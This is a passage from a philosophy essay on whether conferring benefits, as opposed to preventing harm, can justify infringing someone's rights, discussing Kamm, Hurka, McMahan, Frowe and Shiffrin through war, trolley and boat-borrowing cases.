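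### Goods that are too small to count, or in the wrong place

Kamm also holds that some goods are irrelevant in certain choices. In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she considers a rescuer who can either save one stranger's life or save another stranger's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide whom to save, because the first stranger would then lose an equal chance of living for something trivial. Whether a good is irrelevant depends on what else is at stake, so curing a sore throat can still matter when the alternative is curing an earache.

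Like Thomson's constraint on adding up small gains, this principle sorts goods by size. The standard example of an irrelevant good, curing a sore throat, averts a harm, while a pure benefit as large as a life would count as relevant. The principle also concerns only whom to help when helping infringes nobody's rights.

Kamm also thinks that even a very large good can be irrelevant to a decision. Suppose a doctor and a janitor need the same organ, and the doctor would go on to save five other people if he got it. Kamm tells Voorhoeve that the doctor should not have priority. But suppose someone has several organs to distribute, and five of the people who need them are on the far side of a river she is too weak to cross. Kamm thinks she may give the first organ to a patient who will then be strong enough to carry the rest over, in preference to one who will not. Favoring the more useful patient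 saves five extra people in both cases, but Kamm counts their survival only in the river case, because only there does the patient's usefulness help to distribute the resource at hand. So whether a good is relevant to a decision can depend on how it is connected with what the agent is doing.

### Economic gains and the justification of war

Every large war kills innocent people, so philosophers of war have to decide which goods can justify harming them. On the traditional theory, a war must have a *just cause*, such as resisting an invasion or stopping a genocide, and must be *proportionate*, meaning that its harm must not be excessive compared with the relevant good. Philosophers disagree about what makes a good relevant.

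Hurka distinguishes *sufficient* just causes, which can justify going to war on their own, from *contributing* just causes, which cannot. Once a sufficient cause exists, contributing causes become legitimate aims and count toward proportionality. Disarming an aggressor and deterring future aggressors are contributing causes. He thinks freeing Afghan women from the Taliban's repression was another, which would not have justified the 2001 war if the Taliban had not sheltered terrorists. He compares criminal punishment, where the chance that someone will commit a crime does not justify locking him up beforehand but can affect his sentence once he has committed one. Hurka finds no common feature that makes something a contributing cause.

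Other goods do not count at all, and Hurka writes that "killing cannot be justified by merely economic goods." His verdicts look different when sorted by the three kinds of gain distinguished earlier.

| What the war would do | Kind of gain | Does it help to justify the war? |
|---|---|---|
| End a recession | Relief | No |
| Prevent a recession that another country would cause by lawfully stopping its oil exports | Protection | No |
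| Prevent a recession that an aggressor would cause by occupying oil-producing countries | Protection | Yes |
| Speed up scientific research | Enrichment | No |

Protection may prevent the same factory closures and job losses in both cases, so Hurka distinguishes them by whether the harm prevented is wrongful. On his view, averting a harm that wrongs nobody does no more to justify harming an innocent person than conferring a benefit does, because neither is relevant.

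In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka later explains the oil case differently. He suggests that economic goods may count when they result from achieving the just cause, but not when they result only from the means of achieving it. Expelling the aggressor keeps the price of oil down, whereas a wartime boom comes from building tanks. Similarly, the coalition that the United States assembled for the Gulf War helped to bring about the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians, but Hurka thinks most people would deny that this helped to justify the war, because assembling the coalition was only a means. By contrast, if the Iraq War had ended Iraq's payments to the families of suicide bombers and so encouraged a settlement, the settlement would have counted. On this account, a pure benefit could qualify if it resulted from achieving the just cause, though Hurka still excludes some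 goods whatever their source, such as citizens' pleasure in a victory.

### Why McMahan abandoned the No Sense Argument

McMahan once defended a stricter view, on which only the goods in the just cause itself, or those that help to achieve it, could count toward proportionality. His argument, which Hurka named the *No Sense Argument*, was that only certain goals can justify the killing involved in war. If other goods counted, then goods that cannot justify war would help to justify it, which makes no sense.

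In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan calls the argument "badly mistaken" and identifies two main errors. One was his assumption that a goal too minor to justify killing could not be part of a just cause. A government might censor the press, restrict religion, rig elections, force people into jobs and jail dissenters for short terms. Perhaps no single one of these wrongs would make its leaders liable to be killed, but all of them together could. Ending each wrong would then be part of a just cause, even though ending that wrong alone would not be a just cause.

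His other error, which bears more directly on rights, was to overlook the difference between two kinds of proportionality, which correspond to two justifications for harming people. *Narrow proportionality* limits what one may do to someone who is liable to harm because he is responsible for a wrongful threat. *Wide proportionality*, which belongs to the lesser-evil justification, limits what one may do to people who are not liable. McMahan (2016) explains in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that the wide standard is much stricter. One may do more harm to a culpable attacker than he threatens to do, but one may harm an innocent bystander only to prevent significantly more harm than one causes.

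Part of the No Sense Argument holds for narrow proportionality. An attacker is liable to harm that will stop the wrong he is responsible for, but not to harm for the sake of an unrelated good whose absence is not his fault. McMahan concedes that this is trivial, because it follows from the meaning of "liable". Innocent people are not liable to be harmed for *any* purpose, so in their case the restriction gives no reason to count some purposes and ignore others.

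McMahan thinks that economic gains can count in wide proportionality. Suppose that America's entry into the Second World War had foreseeably made some Americans poorer and others very much richer. He thinks the gains could have outweighed the losses, and that the same could be true if both groups had been British. If the same people had both lost and gained, gains equal to the losses might be enough. Philosophers rarely say outright, as McMahan does here, that benefits to some can justify harm to innocent others. But many of those who gained from the wartime boom had been out of work, so the example is not purely one of enrichment. The harm is also economic, and he does not say that prosperity could justify killing anyone.

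He agrees with Hurka and Kamm that some goods have no weight against at least certain types of harm, and that others have less weight than equally good effects of a different type. He suspects that this is mostly a matter of justice in distributing harms and benefits. But he denies that the harm one averts must always be wrongful. He imagines a famine in one country that a neighbor could relieve only by imposing great hardship, though not starvation, on its own people. The neighbor may be justified in refusing. The starving country might still be justified in seizing the food by force, even though nobody has wronged it and the people it would have to attack are not liable to attack.

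### Kamm's proposal

Kamm criticized the No Sense Argument in the third chapter of *Ethics for Enemies* (2011). In her main counterexample, country A unjustly attacks country B, which can defend itself only by killing more of A's soldiers than its defense alone would justify. But if B gives in, country C will attack A and kill those soldiers and many others. Kamm thinks B may fight because the lives this would save from C help to justify the killing, even though saving them is not part of B's just cause.

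McMahan agrees that B may fight and gives two explanations. One is a *combined justification*, in which each soldier is liable to some harm for his part in the aggression, and the rest of the harm is justified as the lesser evil. The other is that B does the soldiers no harm in the relevant sense, because they would have died anyway. McMahan judges proportionality against the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened if B had not fought.

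Kamm is less willing to disregard a loss because the victims would otherwise have been worse off. In another of her cases, bombing a munitions store reduces the local civilians' food supply but also scares away criminals who would have killed them all. She still regards the lost food as a bad effect that needs justifying. McMahan replies that the bombing either does not harm the civilians or does them a *compensated harm*, which is permissible because the same act spares them a greater one.

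He also thinks a pure benefit could compensate someone in the same way, even if pure benefits weigh less than averted harms of the same size, partly because we already accept pure benefits as compensation for losses that people impose on each other. This is weaker support than it may seem. Compensating a person for a loss is different from being entitled to impose it, and the compensation he describes benefits the victim himself, whereas the owner of the boat gets nothing from the swimmer's day out.

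McMahan's other reason is that saving someone's life enables the person to go on receiving pure benefits rather than preventing an intrinsic harm. Suppose that the drowning swimmer would die painlessly in the middle of a happy life. Being dead is not a bad condition for her, so on the non-comparative view of harm, a rescuer would spare her no harm. Her death is not a harm on the temporal view either because, as McMahan notes, becoming worse off requires two states of a person to compare, and after her death there is only one. On the counterfactual view, her death is a harm, but so is missing the trip to the island. A defender of the strong thesis who wants to permit the rescue therefore needs another reason to treat losing a future, but not missing an additional good, as a harm. The most natural reason is that she already had that future to look forward to, but this depends on what she could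 expect as well as on her condition.

Kamm's positive proposal distinguishes an *aim* of an action from a *condition* of it. In an example she uses elsewhere, a host gives a party to have fun. She would not give it unless she expected her guests to help clean up afterwards, but getting the cleaning done is not her aim. Blum and Goldberg (2014), in *War for the Wrong Reasons*, explain how Kamm applies this distinction to the decision to go to war. On her view, a country with a bad motive may permissibly start a war if it knows that the war will achieve a just cause and fights only on that condition. Kamm argues that goods outside the just cause can also help to make a war proportionate when they are conditions of fighting, but not when they are aims.

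Kamm illustrates this with a war that would be proportionate if it killed up to 100 enemy civilians as a side effect. In her example, winning will kill 110 but also save 200 other enemy civilians. She tentatively thinks the country is permitted to fight. But if it could win while killing only 100, it would not be permitted to choose a method that kills ten more in order to save the 200, because the additional good can help justify only the deaths that victory requires.

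McMahan finds it strange that a good should count for less because someone is trying to bring it about. He grants that the ten deaths are harder to justify when victory does not require them, because they then become a means of saving the 200. But ten is so much smaller than 200 that saving the 200 might justify the deaths anyway. And if it would be permissible to cause two harms by separate acts, it should be permissible to cause both by one act with the same good effects. Hurka also finds Kamm too strict. In *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War* (2014), he argues that aims such as disarming an aggressor can justify harms beyond those the original cause requires.

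Kamm calls her view the "Asymmetrical Justification of Harm." In her example, the good that can justify harming someone and the good that cannot both consist of saving 200 people from death, so the asymmetry is not between harms and benefits. Like the trolley cases, the example leaves open what she would say if the 200 stood to become happier instead.

### Should any good be excluded?

More recent work has tended to move away from strict limits. In *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory*, Hjorthen and Pattison (2023) defend what they call the Permissive View, which counts every good and bad effect of a war or cyberattack, however trivial, but gives different effects different weights. For example, harm one does weighs more than harm one fails to prevent, and benefits to people who are already unjustly privileged may even count against an act. Hjorthen and Pattison leave aside whether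 many small benefits can together outweigh a serious harm.

They mainly object that Hurka counts economic losses against a war but does not count economic gains in its favor. One cannot tell whether a war will cause net economic harm without counting the gains, and they point out that Hurka has since accepted that gains count when they reduce a net loss. He could still refuse to count gains beyond those that offset losses, since offsetting a loss is not the same as creating a surplus. They reply that economic gains always affect people's well-being and opportunities too.

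Hjorthen and Pattison also reject Christopher Eberle's proposal that a good is relevant only if people have a right to it. In 2014, hackers attacked Sony Pictures, and cinemas pulled its comedy about Kim Jong Un. If Sony could have blocked the attack with active countermeasures, Hjorthen and Pattison think, the pleasure of thousands of filmgoers would have been one reason to use them, although nobody has a right to see a particular comedy. That seems correct, but such countermeasures would disrupt other people's networks little or not at all, and the hackers are not innocent. The example therefore shows only that pleasure can count when innocent people would suffer almost no harm.

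Another of their arguments concerns a culpable attacker whom we can stop by killing her with either a disfiguring gunshot or poison. We should choose the poison to spare her innocent family some anguish. From this, they infer too quickly that the anguish must also count when we ask whether killing her is proportionate. A consideration might be a good enough reason to choose one way of doing something over another without being able to justify doing it at all. For example, once a rescue was under way, a contented person's pleasure might be a reason to take one stranger's boat rather than another's, but still be no reason to take a boat in the first place.

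Hjorthen and Pattison do not challenge the view, which they associate with Shiffrin, that averting a harm matters more than conferring an equal benefit. The Permissive View is therefore compatible with the weak thesis, though not with the strong one.

### From wars to boats

Hurka reasons from individual self-defense to war because he thinks our intuitions about individuals are often clearer, though he says the parallel is suggestive but not decisive. Using his conclusions about war to settle what individuals may do would reverse that reasoning. There are also specific reasons to doubt that those conclusions apply to individuals.

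The size of the harm done by war may explain some of what Hurka says about recessions. War kills people, and a job or a higher income is worth much less to each person than a life. If gains have to be comparable in size to the harm they justify, ending a recession would be irrelevant to justifying a war for the same reason that curing a sore throat is irrelevant to choosing which of two lives to save. This would explain why economic gains cannot make a war proportionate even when it falls just short without them. It would also imply that the same gains could count when the infringement is as mild as borrowing a boat. But size can't explain why ending a recession should count if an aggressor caused it but not if an equally bad one had a lawful cause. To explain that, Hurka needs either his appeal to wrongs or his later distinction between causal routes.

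The appeal to wrongs does not cover all lesser-evil cases, since nobody has wronged the swimmer with a cramp. McMahan's distinction explains why the appeal seemed plausible in war, where the main targets are supposedly liable to attack because of a wrong. The boat's owner is like the civilian bystander, and harming bystanders to avert a threat can be justified even if the threat is not wrongful.

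There may also be practical reasons to restrict the goods that count in war. Hjorthen and Pattison consider whether governments would abuse a permissive rule by citing economic or technological advantages, and they allow that a stricter rule might be justified in practice even though all goods ultimately matter. The same concern would apply to any powerful institution that stood to gain from its own estimates of the benefits. It has little to do with whether a benefit to one person can outweigh another person's claim when the facts are clear.

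Kamm's requirement that someone have a complaint if the good does not come about is the restriction in this debate that applies most easily outside war. It does not require a wrongdoer, and it seems to favor the drowning swimmer over the contented one. But the contented swimmer would also be worse off without the boat, so being worse off can't be enough to give someone a complaint. One possible explanation for the difference is that other people have a duty to save the drowning swimmer but not to take the contented one to her island.

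## Does the permission to infringe rights come from a duty to rescue?

Most people think that anyone who can easily save the drowning swimmer has a duty to save her, and that nobody has a duty to take the contented swimmer to her island. This might be why a passer-by may take a stranger's boat for the rescue but not for the outing. The idea draws on the work of the philosopher Helen Frowe, who defends the *Requirement Thesis* in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018). According to this thesis, someone who has a lesser-evil justification for harming one person for the sake of others must ordinarily act on it. Frowe therefore thinks that the bystander in the trolley case has to turn the trolley, while most philosophers who believe in rights think that she may turn it or leave it alone.

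### Frowe's argument

Applied to the trolley, her argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Cases in which someone has a lesser-evil justification for harming one person for the sake of others are rescue cases.
2. If one can minimize harm to other people at a reasonable cost to oneself, and without violating any rights, one must do so.
3. Turning the trolley infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but because the infringement is justified, it does not violate that right.
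4. Turning the trolley does not impose an unreasonable cost on the bystander.
5. Therefore, the bystander must turn the trolley.

Classifying lesser-evil cases as rescues fits the standard examples. Rodin even calls his case of the man who knocks over a bystander while rushing to save an infant "Nondefensive rescue". But philosophers picked out the category using examples of rescue, not by surveying every possible justification for infringing a right. The premise that lesser-evil cases are rescues therefore leaves open whether a large benefit could justify an infringement in some other way.

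Some philosophers deny that turning the trolley is justified. Thomson, who had defended turning it, later changed her mind. Others, including Alec Walen and David Wasserman, say that turning the trolley would make the bystander a killer, and that this is too much to ask of anyone. The burden can't just be distress, since we could suppose that the bystander will immediately forget the episode. And if it is the moral seriousness of killing, we already took that into account when we judged that she may turn the trolley.

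Frowe proposes that the reasons that ground the permission to turn the trolley also ground a duty to turn it. The duty cannot itself be what justifies turning the trolley, because Frowe holds that the duty to rescue lapses when a rescue would violate someone's rights. We therefore have to know that turning the trolley is justified before we can conclude that the bystander has a duty to turn it, and using the duty to justify turning it would be circular.

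### From the duty to the asymmetry

This suggests an explanation of the asymmetry, though it is an inference from Frowe's argument, which covers preventing harm but not conferring benefits. Perhaps saving a life can outweigh a claim because people must save one another when nothing counts against it. If nobody ever has to provide an outing, there is no comparable duty to weigh against the owner's claim.

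We can turn this into a *duty test*. Suppose the passer-by owned the boat and could use it with almost no sacrifice. The gain can count against a stranger's claim to his boat if and only if she would then have a duty to provide that gain. The rescue passes this test, but the outing doesn't.

The test has some appeal. The owner's claim puts the passer-by under a duty to leave his boat alone. If she takes it for the outing, he can complain that she could have respected his claim without neglecting anybody, but he can't say this if she takes it to save a life. Thomson denied that the drowning swimmer has a claim to be saved, but the test doesn't require one, because a person can have a duty to help someone who has no claim to the help.

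The test is still needed even if one accepts the Requirement Thesis for rescue cases, because Frowe's reason for it there does not extend to conferring benefits. Frowe thinks that justifications bring duties in rescue cases because one must minimize harm when one can do so permissibly and without unreasonable sacrifice. The corresponding principle for benefits would be that one must make others as happy as possible under the same conditions. Anyone who denies a duty to enrich people will reject that principle, and will then have no reason to think that a justification for enriching someone would bring a duty. They therefore cannot conclude that nobody is justified in taking the boat to bring the contented swimmer to the island just because nobody has a duty to do so.

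The duty test has to set aside the harm the rescuer actually faces and depend on whether she would have a duty if helping would do her little harm. In an interview with Daniel Rhodes, *Self Defense Necessary Force and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, Frowe says that she can be required to save someone from drowning even if she would end up with wet clothes, mild hypothermia or a broken arm, but not if she would lose a leg. If the lake is so rough that the passer-by will probably lose a leg, she has no duty to row out, but if she is brave enough to go anyway, she may surely still take the boat. The absence of an actual duty therefore doesn't show that there is no permission, even in a rescue.

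The test must also depend on what other people would owe the person who gains. Suppose the swimmer with a cramp reaches the boat and takes it herself. She wrongs nobody if she chooses to swim ashore in pain, so she may have no duty to spare herself the pain. Yet she still seems to be permitted to use the boat. A defender of the test can say that her relief counts because a passer-by would have had a duty to provide it.

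### Permissions without duties

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reject the principle that one must minimize harm whenever one can do so without unreasonable sacrifice and without violating rights. They start from Frowe's concession that the reasons for and against infringing a right are sometimes exactly balanced, and that one may then choose whether to infringe it. If the balance has to be exact, such cases will be rare. Suppose that the reason to save five people exactly balances the reason not to kill the workman. If turning the trolley would also save a sixth person's leg, the balance would tip, and the bystander would have to turn it.

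Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept a revised principle, on which one must minimize harm if the moral reasons to do so outweigh the moral reasons to refrain and the sacrifice required is reasonable. But they think two sets of reasons can fail to outweigh each other without being exactly balanced. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms has more reason to join the one that pays slightly more. But if someone is torn between corporate law and philosophy, the reasons for the two careers may be *roughly balanced*, so that a slightly better offer from the law firm does not settle the choice.

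They think the trolley case resembles the choice between careers. In their illustration, the bystander may not turn the trolley to save one person, may choose whether to turn it if she would save between three and eighteen, and must turn it if she would save a hundred. In their simple model, if saving N lives is enough to make infringing a right permissible, then saving more than M × N lives makes it required, where M is greater than 1. Suppose M is 5. If N is 3 for turning the trolley, the bystander has a choice when she can save between 3 and 15 people. If N is 100 for pushing the workman in front of it, she has a choice between 100 and 500, so the range is wider when the right is more stringent.

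One might object that saving another life is nothing like getting a slightly higher salary. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the right not to be killed is so stringent that one more life will not always be decisive. That is plausible when the number of people saved rises from five to six. It is harder to believe that saving eighteen people leaves matters as undecided as saving three, and someone who thinks infringing the right is optional across that whole range may need a different explanation.

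Rough balance is only a minor problem for the duty test. If the bystander may leave the five to die, she has no duty to save them. But she would have had that duty if the workman had not been there, so their lives still pass the test. A reason that would create a duty if nothing opposed it can fail to create one when it conflicts with a stringent right.

A distinction that Gordon-Solmon and Pummer mention in a footnote is more threatening. The philosopher Joshua Gert distinguishes the *requiring* strength of a reason, its power to make an act required, from its *justifying* strength, its power to make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. Let R be the requiring strength of the reasons against an act, and J the justifying strength of the reasons for it. The act is permissible if

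J ≥ R.

Suppose the owner's claim to his boat gives the passer-by a reason not to take it, with a requiring strength of 60. Suppose also that the reason to provide the island trip has a requiring strength of 0, so that nobody ever has to provide it, but a justifying strength of 70. Taking the boat for the outing would then be permissible. The numbers are invented, but the example shows what is missing from the rescue explanation. The absence of a duty to enrich people implies only that the reason to enrich them has little or no requiring strength. To know whether that reason could justify infringing a right, we also need to know its justifying strength.

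One's own interests seem to provide reasons that justify an act without requiring it. Pummer, in *The Rules of Rescue*, holds that the requirement to help others can yield to reasons based on autonomy and on what the helper would lose. Someone who would lose her legs by saving a stranger may refuse, but she would do nothing wrong by making the sacrifice. Her interest in her legs therefore makes refusing permissible without making it required.

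This example doesn't show that pleasure can justify taking other people's boats. As Frowe points out to Rhodes, someone may apparently save one of his own legs rather than both of a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that he may break a stranger's leg to avoid breaking his own. So a reason that justifies failing to help might not justify harming. Frowe also thinks that if people had a permission to give their own interests extra weight, it would help to justify harming as well as failing to save. Because it doesn't justify harming, she doubts that it explains why we may sometimes fail to save.

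If Frowe is right, the most familiar example of a merely justifying reason disappears. That helps the duty test a little, since a reason to enrich someone could then be the exception among reasons. But rejecting one type of merely justifying reason doesn't show that there are none, and a reason to make another person happy is very different from a reason to protect one's own leg.

Other defenses of the option not to turn the trolley loosen the connection between permissions and duties in different ways. *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon 2023) develops three compatible accounts. One appeals to parity, a type of rough balance, and another to prerogatives, which are permissions to depart from what would be best overall. The third, the Permissible Moral Mistakes Account, appeals to acts that a person morally should not do but that are not wrong, such as staying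 home when a friend could really use help moving house. If leaving five people to die can be a mistake of this type, a strong moral reason to save them may fail to create a duty even when the reasons are not roughly balanced.

Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also argues that Frowe's principle about minimizing harm is false, and he discusses an argument by Kamm that the bystander may leave the trolley alone. Some defenders of this option appeal to inviolability. The workman is already less inviolable if killing him is permitted, and he would be even less so if it were required, because nobody would be allowed to spare him. Requiring people to harm him is therefore harder to justify than permitting it. This argument does not depend on what the others stand to gain, so if it works for rescues, a benefit could also be large enough to permit infringing a right but too small to require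 it.

### Duties to make people better off

The rescue explanation also relies on the doubtful assumption that there is at most a weak duty to enrich people. Parents, for example, have to do more than keep their children safe and free from pain. A father who could easily give his daughter music, games and holidays, but never bothers, fails her even if she is content. But if he can't afford a piano, he may not break into a neighbor's house so that she can play one. Similarly, if the passer-by has promised the swimmer an outing to the island, she may not take a stranger's boat to provide it. Her promise would give her a duty to provide the outing and the swimmer a claim to it, but it would not weaken the owner's right to the boat.

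In these cases, someone has a duty to benefit another person but still may not infringe a third person's right. One could restrict the test to duties that anyone would have, whatever their roles or promises, but the natural reason for treating those duties as special is the difference we were trying to explain: parents and promisors must use their own resources, whereas rescuers may sometimes use other people's. The case of states is less clear. They have duties to provide education and other benefits, and they tax people to fund them, but many philosophers deny that fair taxation infringes anyone's rights.

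Very large benefits that take almost no effort to provide raise a different problem, because a duty to provide them would not depend on a role or a promise. Suppose a woman on a train overhears a contented stranger mention a childhood friend he lost touch with long ago. She knows where the friend lives, and she can see that a reunion would bring both of them years of additional happiness. She only has to tell the stranger. It seems wrong for her to keep quiet out of sheer indifference. If she has a duty to speak, then some pure benefits pass the duty test, and the rescue explanation does not support the strong thesis.

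It could still support the weak thesis. One way to compare duties is by how much a person must bear to fulfill them. On Frowe's view, a person may have to break their own arm to save a life. The woman on the train surely doesn't have to break hers to bring about the reunion, even if it would add as much to the friends' lives as a rescue would.

Suppose we must bear a loss of up to 20 points to avert 100 points of harm, but only up to 2 points to confer 100 points of benefit. If the loss we may impose on others for a gain is proportional to the loss we must bear for it ourselves, a point of benefit counts for a tenth as much as a point of averted harm. So if it takes 60 points of averted harm to justify taking the boat, it would take 600 points of benefit.

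The duty to benefit people might also have an upper limit. Perhaps nobody ever has to give up more than an afternoon to make a contented stranger happier, however much the stranger would gain. If so, and if the same limit applies to what we may impose on others, the strong thesis would be true of every claim whose infringement would be worse for its holder than losing an afternoon, and the weak thesis would be true of the rest.

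This reasoning is weakest where it moves from what we must bear ourselves to what we may impose on others. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman to save five, but few think she would have to turn it onto herself. So, at least when lives are at stake, we may sometimes impose a harm on someone else that we would not have to bear ourselves.

### What the owner would have had to give

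The case of the father and the piano suggests that we should look at the neighbor's duty rather than the father's. The father's duty to his daughter doesn't bind the neighbor, who would bear the loss. Frowe's later work lets us develop this thought.

She explains to Rhodes that the duty to rescue is fundamentally a duty to be useful to others, limited because individuals are not mere tools for the greater good. She calls this the *Limited Use View*. If Alice will lose both legs and Ben only one, someone who can save only one of them should normally save Alice. But someone who would have to give up his own leg to save both of Alice's may refuse, because she has no claim that he make such a sacrifice to be useful to her.

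Frowe (2026), in *Help!*, develops the view into a general account of rescue. The account is agent-neutral, which means that the limits on the duty to rescue come from limits on the duty to use ourselves as a means for the benefit of others, not from each person's permission to care more about his own interests. Frowe connects a person's right to refrain from saving someone with the wrongness of forcing him to do it. She applies the account to property in things that can prevent harm and to the duty to act on lesser-evil justifications. She still calls the lesser-evil cases rescues in a chapter title, "The Duty to Enact Lesser-Evil Rescues".

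A second explanation of the asymmetry, also an inference, is based on the boat owner's duty to rescue. If he were standing on the shore, he would have to lend his boat to save the drowning swimmer, since a scraped hull and a lost afternoon are much less than a person must bear to save a life, but he would not have to lend it for a trip to the island. Taking the boat for the rescue therefore makes him contribute only what he would have owed, while taking it for the outing makes him contribute more. This explanation is better than the one based on the passer-by's duty because it explains why her promise to the swimmer makes no difference, and why the father's duty to his daughter does not permit him to use his neighbor's piano.

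A duty to rescue does not explain the trolley case, because the workman had no duty to give his life for the five. Thomson's remark about blood is also a difficulty, because it implies that a person can owe something that others may not take. One could reply that bodies have more protection than boats, which most of us believe anyway. The explanation would then cover only fairly mild infringements of property rights, but the asymmetry is easiest to believe in those cases.

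The owner's duty may also extend to some pure benefits. If he would lose nothing by lending the boat, and the loan would transform a contented stranger's life, perhaps he should lend it. His position would then be like that of the woman on the train.

### Where rescue ends

Whether we appeal to the passer-by's duty to rescue or the owner's, we need to know what counts as a rescue. Under Frowe's principle, one must minimize harm to others. On the counterfactual view of harm, this also requires us to provide benefits when we can do so at little sacrifice to ourselves, so the asymmetry between preventing harm and conferring benefits disappears. On the temporal view, the principle requires us to protect people from losses but not to enrich them, so someone whose well-being is about to fall from +150 to +50 would be a candidate for rescue.

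*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* gives the duty a narrower scope. The duty concerns saving people from serious danger, so preventing a very happy person from becoming moderately happy would probably not be a rescue. It is a duty of justice that arises from the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, separate from any general requirement to prevent harm. But the requirement of an encounter does not explain the permission well. If someone in a distant city could steer the boat to the drowning swimmer by remote control, it would seem just as permissible for him to use it as for the passer-by, whether or not he had the same duty.

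The swimmer's danger seems to matter more than how near anyone is to her. If so, we need to explain why other people should have to respond to danger or suffering but not to a missed pleasure. Frowe's point that individuals are not mere tools doesn't explain this, since the owner is no less useful to others when they take his boat for a rescue than for an outing.

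## Is suffering a harm different in kind from going without a benefit?

Danger and suffering may obligate other people in ways that missed pleasures do not because being harmed differs in kind from going without a benefit. Seana Shiffrin defends this idea in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She discusses lawsuits in which a child with a painful, untreatable condition seeks damages from the people responsible for his existence. If he could not have existed without the condition, and his life is worth living overall, many people think he has nothing to sue for. Joel Feinberg compared the defendants to a rescuer who unavoidably breaks a drowning man's arm while saving him. The man can hardly demand compensation for the arm, since he is far better off than he would have been. Shiffrin thinks this comparison ignores the difference between sparing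 someone a greater harm and giving him a benefit.

### The broken arm and the gold

Shiffrin takes the non-comparative view, and her list of harms includes pain, disability, broken limbs and death. She proposes that these conditions all put a person's life in conflict with his will, so that he has to endure circumstances he could otherwise have shaped. On her view, the rescuer in Feinberg's example does harm the man by breaking his arm. The rescuer also benefits him, and she is justified because she spares him something worse.

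Now suppose a man is unconscious but in no danger, and breaking his arm would give him a superb memory, encyclopedic knowledge, twenty extra IQ points or the ability to eat and drink immoderately without side effects. These are some of Shiffrin's examples of pure benefits. She thinks it would be wrong to break his arm for any of them, even though he could reasonably choose the same trade for himself.

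In her best-known case, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who don't need more money. The only way he can deliver it is to drop a hundred cubes of gold bullion from a plane. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of an islander called Unlucky. The gold may well leave Unlucky better off on balance, just as the rescue left the drowning man better off. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky can still demand damages, while the drowning man can't.

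Shiffrin thinks the two cases still seem different if we suppose that consent was equally likely in both, according to a teaching handout on the paper, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*. This is her answer to the obvious explanation, that the drowning man would have agreed to the broken arm and Unlucky might not have. She explains the difference by appeal to the will. Someone who chooses to undergo a harm partly closes the gap between his life and his will, but he cannot do this if another person makes the choice for him. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) adds that a patient harmed by surgery may still claim compensation for the harm, even if she is glad, all things considered, that the surgeon gave her a benefit without asking.

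The gold case has two problems. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout points out that Wealthy risks killing people, which would be objectionable even if every cube missed. Money and broken bones may also be so different that there is no fact about whether Unlucky came out ahead. The handout has another pair of cases that avoids both problems. It seems fine to burn an unconscious man's arm if this is the only way to keep his face from burning, but much less clearly fine to burn his arm to make his face staggeringly attractive. But a burned face may be a bigger loss than great beauty is a gain, so this pair does not ensure that the harm and the benefit are equal in size either.

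Parents who make teenagers stay in and study for benefits years away also seem to be a counterexample. *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* discusses this case while defending a principle based on Shiffrin's, that one may seriously harm a person without consent only to spare that person a greater harm. The defense is partly that the principle covers only serious harm, and an evening of homework is a small imposition. That seems right, but a scraped hull and a lost afternoon are small impositions too, so the principle may not apply to borrowing boats either.

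Shiffrin also describes a weaker version of her asymmetry, which permits harming someone to benefit them but requires a stronger justification than harming them to prevent a greater harm. For example, the benefit might have to be larger than the harm that would have to be averted to justify the same act, or the benefactor might need a good motive and have to accept liability for any damage. Her cases seem to fit this version about as well as the stricter one, so they do not show which is correct.

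### When one person bears the harm and another gains

In Shiffrin's cases, the people harmed without their consent are also the ones who benefit, whereas in the boat cases the owner loses and the swimmer gains. This difference may seem to strengthen the case against benefits as a justification. If a fortune for Unlucky does not justify breaking his arm, a fortune for somebody else surely doesn't, because Unlucky would then get nothing in return for his injury.

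This inference is good if Shiffrin reaches her verdict because benefits weigh too little against harms. It is weaker if she reaches it because nobody else should decide for Unlucky what his arm is worth. That objection to paternalism doesn't apply to the boat, because the swimmer can ask for her trip to the island, and the passer-by who takes the boat isn't claiming to know what is good for its owner. The objection to taking the boat is that the owner has a claim to it, which he also has against rescuers.

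Preventing harm also justifies infringing a person's rights less easily when the harm would fall on someone else. One may break an unconscious man's arm to spare him a somewhat worse injury, but one may not break a bystander's arm to spare the unconscious man that same injury. Suppose a broken arm is a harm of 50 points. Preventing 60 points of harm to the same person might be enough to justify breaking it, while preventing harm to another person might justify it only at 250 points. So the threshold for preventing harm is higher when the harm would fall on someone else, and presumably the threshold for conferring benefits rises too, but the gap between the two thresholds need not widen.

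One of Shiffrin's signs of the difference, whether the person can claim compensation, also disappears in the boat case. Unlucky can claim it and the drowning man cannot, but the boat's owner can ask for the price of a new coat of paint whether the passer-by saved a life or gave someone a treat. Thomson and Rodin both think we may owe something to a person whose rights we were justified in infringing.

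Better support for this step comes from an example in T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975). Some people are willing to sacrifice their health to build a religious monument. Others may reasonably help them get enough to eat but decline to help with the monument, even if the builders would rather have help with the monument. Shiffrin points out that respect for autonomy can't explain this, because donors may direct their help as they like. Our reasons to help other people seem to favor preventing harm over providing benefits even when nobody is choosing on anyone else's behalf, and a defender of the asymmetry thesis needs reasons like these. But Scanlon's donors are giving away their own money, so the example doesn't show whether the same difference applies to what we may do with other people's money.

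### Harm as a difference between outcomes

Shiffrin's argument depends on treating harm as a type of condition. Her main opponents take the counterfactual view, or *counterfactual comparative account*. Neil Feit's *Bad Things* (2023) defends it at length and treats harm and benefit as opposite ends of one continuum. On this account, as on Thomson's way of measuring gains, "preventing a harm" and "conferring a benefit" describe the same thing, an improvement on what would otherwise have happened.

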